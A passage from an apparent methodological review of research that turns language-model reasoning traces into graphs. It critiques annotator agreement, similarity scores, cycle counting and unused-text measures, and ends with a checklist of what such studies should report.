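CRAFT includes a safeguard against annotation errors. It weights each edge in a trace by adding 0.7 times the annotator's stated confidence to 0.3 times the word overlap between the two steps. It then averages the weights over the five traces, counting a missing edge as zero, and deletes edges with an average below 0.3. An edge that appears in only one trace averages at most 0.2, so CRAFT always deletes it. This removes occasional mistakes, but an error that the annotator repeats in several traces can remain.

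Ling and colleagues tested how accurately models draw edges, using 500 logic problems from the FLD dataset, each with a known proof. They wrote the proofs out as numbered steps and had GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 draw the edges. F1 against the proofs varied by only about 1% between the models, and for any pair of models, both scored 1.0 on most problems. The researchers conclude that building the graph adds no explicit model-specific noise.

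That conclusion is broader than the test supports. A program generates FLD's problems from logical templates and fills them with nonsense facts, so background knowledge can't replace a missing premise. The steps are already numbered, the proof lists the premises for each derived step, and the text contains no plans, doubts or abandoned attempts. Annotating such a proof involves hardly any choices like those in the counting example, where an annotator has to choose between two premises for the answer and decide whether a doubt supports the correction after it.

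The traces CRAFT normally uses are also much longer. When GPT-5.4-nano reasoned freely, it averaged 15.7 steps on FLD and 40.4 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

Models from one developer are even more likely to agree, because they probably share training data and methods and so may misread a passage in the same way. In this test, checking against the known proofs would reveal such a shared error, but ordinary traces have no known proof. The test also left out Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which drew the graphs in half of CRAFT's main experiments.

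Another test changed only the similarity measure, replacing word overlap with embeddings. Final-answer accuracy changed by between −3.8 and +1.2 percentage points across eight combinations of model and dataset. The choice mattered little for CRAFT's purpose, but final-answer accuracy is weak evidence of whether individual edges were right.

### Two annotators for one medical explanation

Patel used less orderly text. The models explained their diagnoses for 50 published cases under three prompts, giving 750 traces, and GPT-5.4 turned these into graphs with an average of 47 nodes and 59 edges. The similarity score for two graphs combines their overlap in findings, diagnoses and descriptive terms such as "acute-onset" with two comparisons of form. One of these compares which types of node each type of edge connects. A separate content score uses only the overlap.

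| Graphs compared | Full score | Content score |
|---|---|---|
| Same trace, GPT-5.4 twice (10 traces) | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| Same trace, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 (20 traces) | 0.593 | 0.125 |
| Different but clinically similar cases | 0.456 | 0.002 |
| Clinically dissimilar cases | 0.458 | 0.001 |
| Graphs with shuffled labels | 0.466 | about 0.001 |

Agreement between two different annotators is only about a third of the way from the level for shuffled labels to the level for a repeat by the same annotator. Some of the gap may come from wording, since the content score counts a finding as shared only if the labels match. But even GPT-5.4 reproduced less than half of the content on its second attempt.

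In a sample of 30 of GPT-5.4's graphs, Patel, a physician, judged 98.4% of the edges correct and estimated that the graphs included 94.8% of the relationships in the text. The 20 traces that Claude annotated came from this sample. A reviewer can evidently approve nearly every edge in a graph that differs greatly from another model's. Lee and colleagues similarly found much higher agreement when a person corrected an existing graph than when people labelled the trace from scratch.

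GPT-5.4 normally received the correct diagnosis when it drew a graph, but withholding the diagnosis made no visible difference. When Patel did this for 20 traces, the new graphs had a similarity of 0.862 to the old ones, no lower than when the procedure was repeated unchanged.

The main finding is that similar cases do not produce noticeably more similar graphs. Patel argues that the annotator doesn't explain this, because two annotators' graphs of the same trace agree more than one annotator's graphs of different cases. This rules out GPT-5.4 making all graphs look alike, but Patel acknowledges that such an unreliable content score could still hide a modest similarity between graphs of similar cases.

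The choice of score also affects the result. With the full score, none of the 15 combinations of model and prompt showed a significant difference between similar and dissimilar cases. With the content score, similar cases overlapped slightly more in all 15, and the difference was significant in seven. This tiny effect doesn't show up in the full score because about 89% of that score comes from comparing form, where any two graphs score high. Most of the rest comes from treating two graphs with no descriptive terms as identical in those terms.

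### Cycles in reasoning models

The claim that reasoning models go in cycles depends first on whether repeated results are merged into one node. Lee and colleagues merge nothing, so a return to an earlier result appears in their graphs as a "restate", "verify" or "support" edge instead of a cycle. In CRAFT, a cycle can form when traces derive the same statements in opposite orders, but a program then deletes the cycle's weakest edge.

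The comparison of cycles in reasoning and base models also depends on whether one counts returns per trace or per line. Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model writes ten lines with one return and a reasoning model writes 100 lines with five. The reasoning model has more returns per trace, but the base model has more per line. Minegishi and colleagues count per trace. They also group lines by type, which makes returns more common than grouping them by content would.

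### Plans and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues found that plans mattered more than calculations when the model could finish its reasoning, but that changing the intervention so the model had to answer at once reversed the ranking.

A graph whose edges run from premises to conclusions would also rank calculations above plans, because a calculation can lead to the answer but no later step uses a plan as a premise. Adding an edge from each plan to the steps that carry it out would raise the plan's importance again. If each step were as long as a paragraph, many plans would share a node with the calculations they introduce, making it impossible to compare the importance of plans and calculations.

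Banfi and colleagues link correct answers to early planning, but their evidence mainly concerns the position of steps. A step's relative position accounted for 54.9% of the importance that a regression assigned to node features in correct traces, compared with 22.8% in incorrect ones. When they hid one type of edge at a time from the classifier, accuracy fell least, by 2.9 points, for the edges that mark planning and checking, compared with 7.5 points for inference edges. The results varied by three to five points between splits of the data, so the ranking is uncertain, but it does not support the idea that plans matter most.

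### Unused text

How much of a trace appears unused depends on what counts as use. The counting example has four off-path steps in a graph of premises and none in a graph with edges for planning and checking. The annotator's instructions can also determine the result. Every step in the reference graphs for *DAG-MATH* had to have a use, so those graphs could not show unused steps. Banfi and colleagues removed every step that GPT-5 Mini labeled redundant.

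The share of off-path steps also depends on whether one measures tokens or predictive dependence. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of prompts, off-path steps contained about 23% of the tokens in ordinary MATH responses but 35.6% of the predictive dependence. On the questions that combine facts from documents, the figures were 27% and 55%.

A graph can't show whether unused text is harmless. When Liu and colleagues removed all off-path steps and had the models answer again, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten model-dataset combinations. Feng and colleagues raised accuracy by removing failed branches, but they used only traces with wrong answers and let the model continue reasoning.

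### The models and tasks behind the findings

Most of the structural findings come from open-weight models working on mathematics, science questions and puzzles. Researchers need a model's weights to measure attention, and companies usually hide the full traces of closed models. Many of the models are also small, or trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independently trained models.

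Patel's study is an exception in both model and task, but it examines prompted explanations, which may differ from the models' hidden reasoning. The few results from other tasks suggest caution in generalizing across tasks. In the short project on legal reasoning, retrieving facts mattered more than planning. Lee and colleagues found that the task affected the pattern of edges more than the model did.

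### What a study should report

Readers can judge a graph of a reasoning trace much better if the study gives:

- the rule for dividing the text, the average number of steps, and the main result under at least one other rule;
- the number of nodes that merging removes, some examples of merged steps, and the result without merging;
- the definition of an edge, including what the annotator should do when two sets of premises would each suffice;
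- the full prompt, since an instruction that every step must have a use can determine the result;
- precision and recall against people who labelled traces from scratch, using traces as long as those in the main analysis;
- the main result, and not only the average scores, with an annotator from another developer;
- the questions and traces that the analysis left out, and how this changes the averages;
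- a comparison with trace length alone, preferably among traces that answer the same question.
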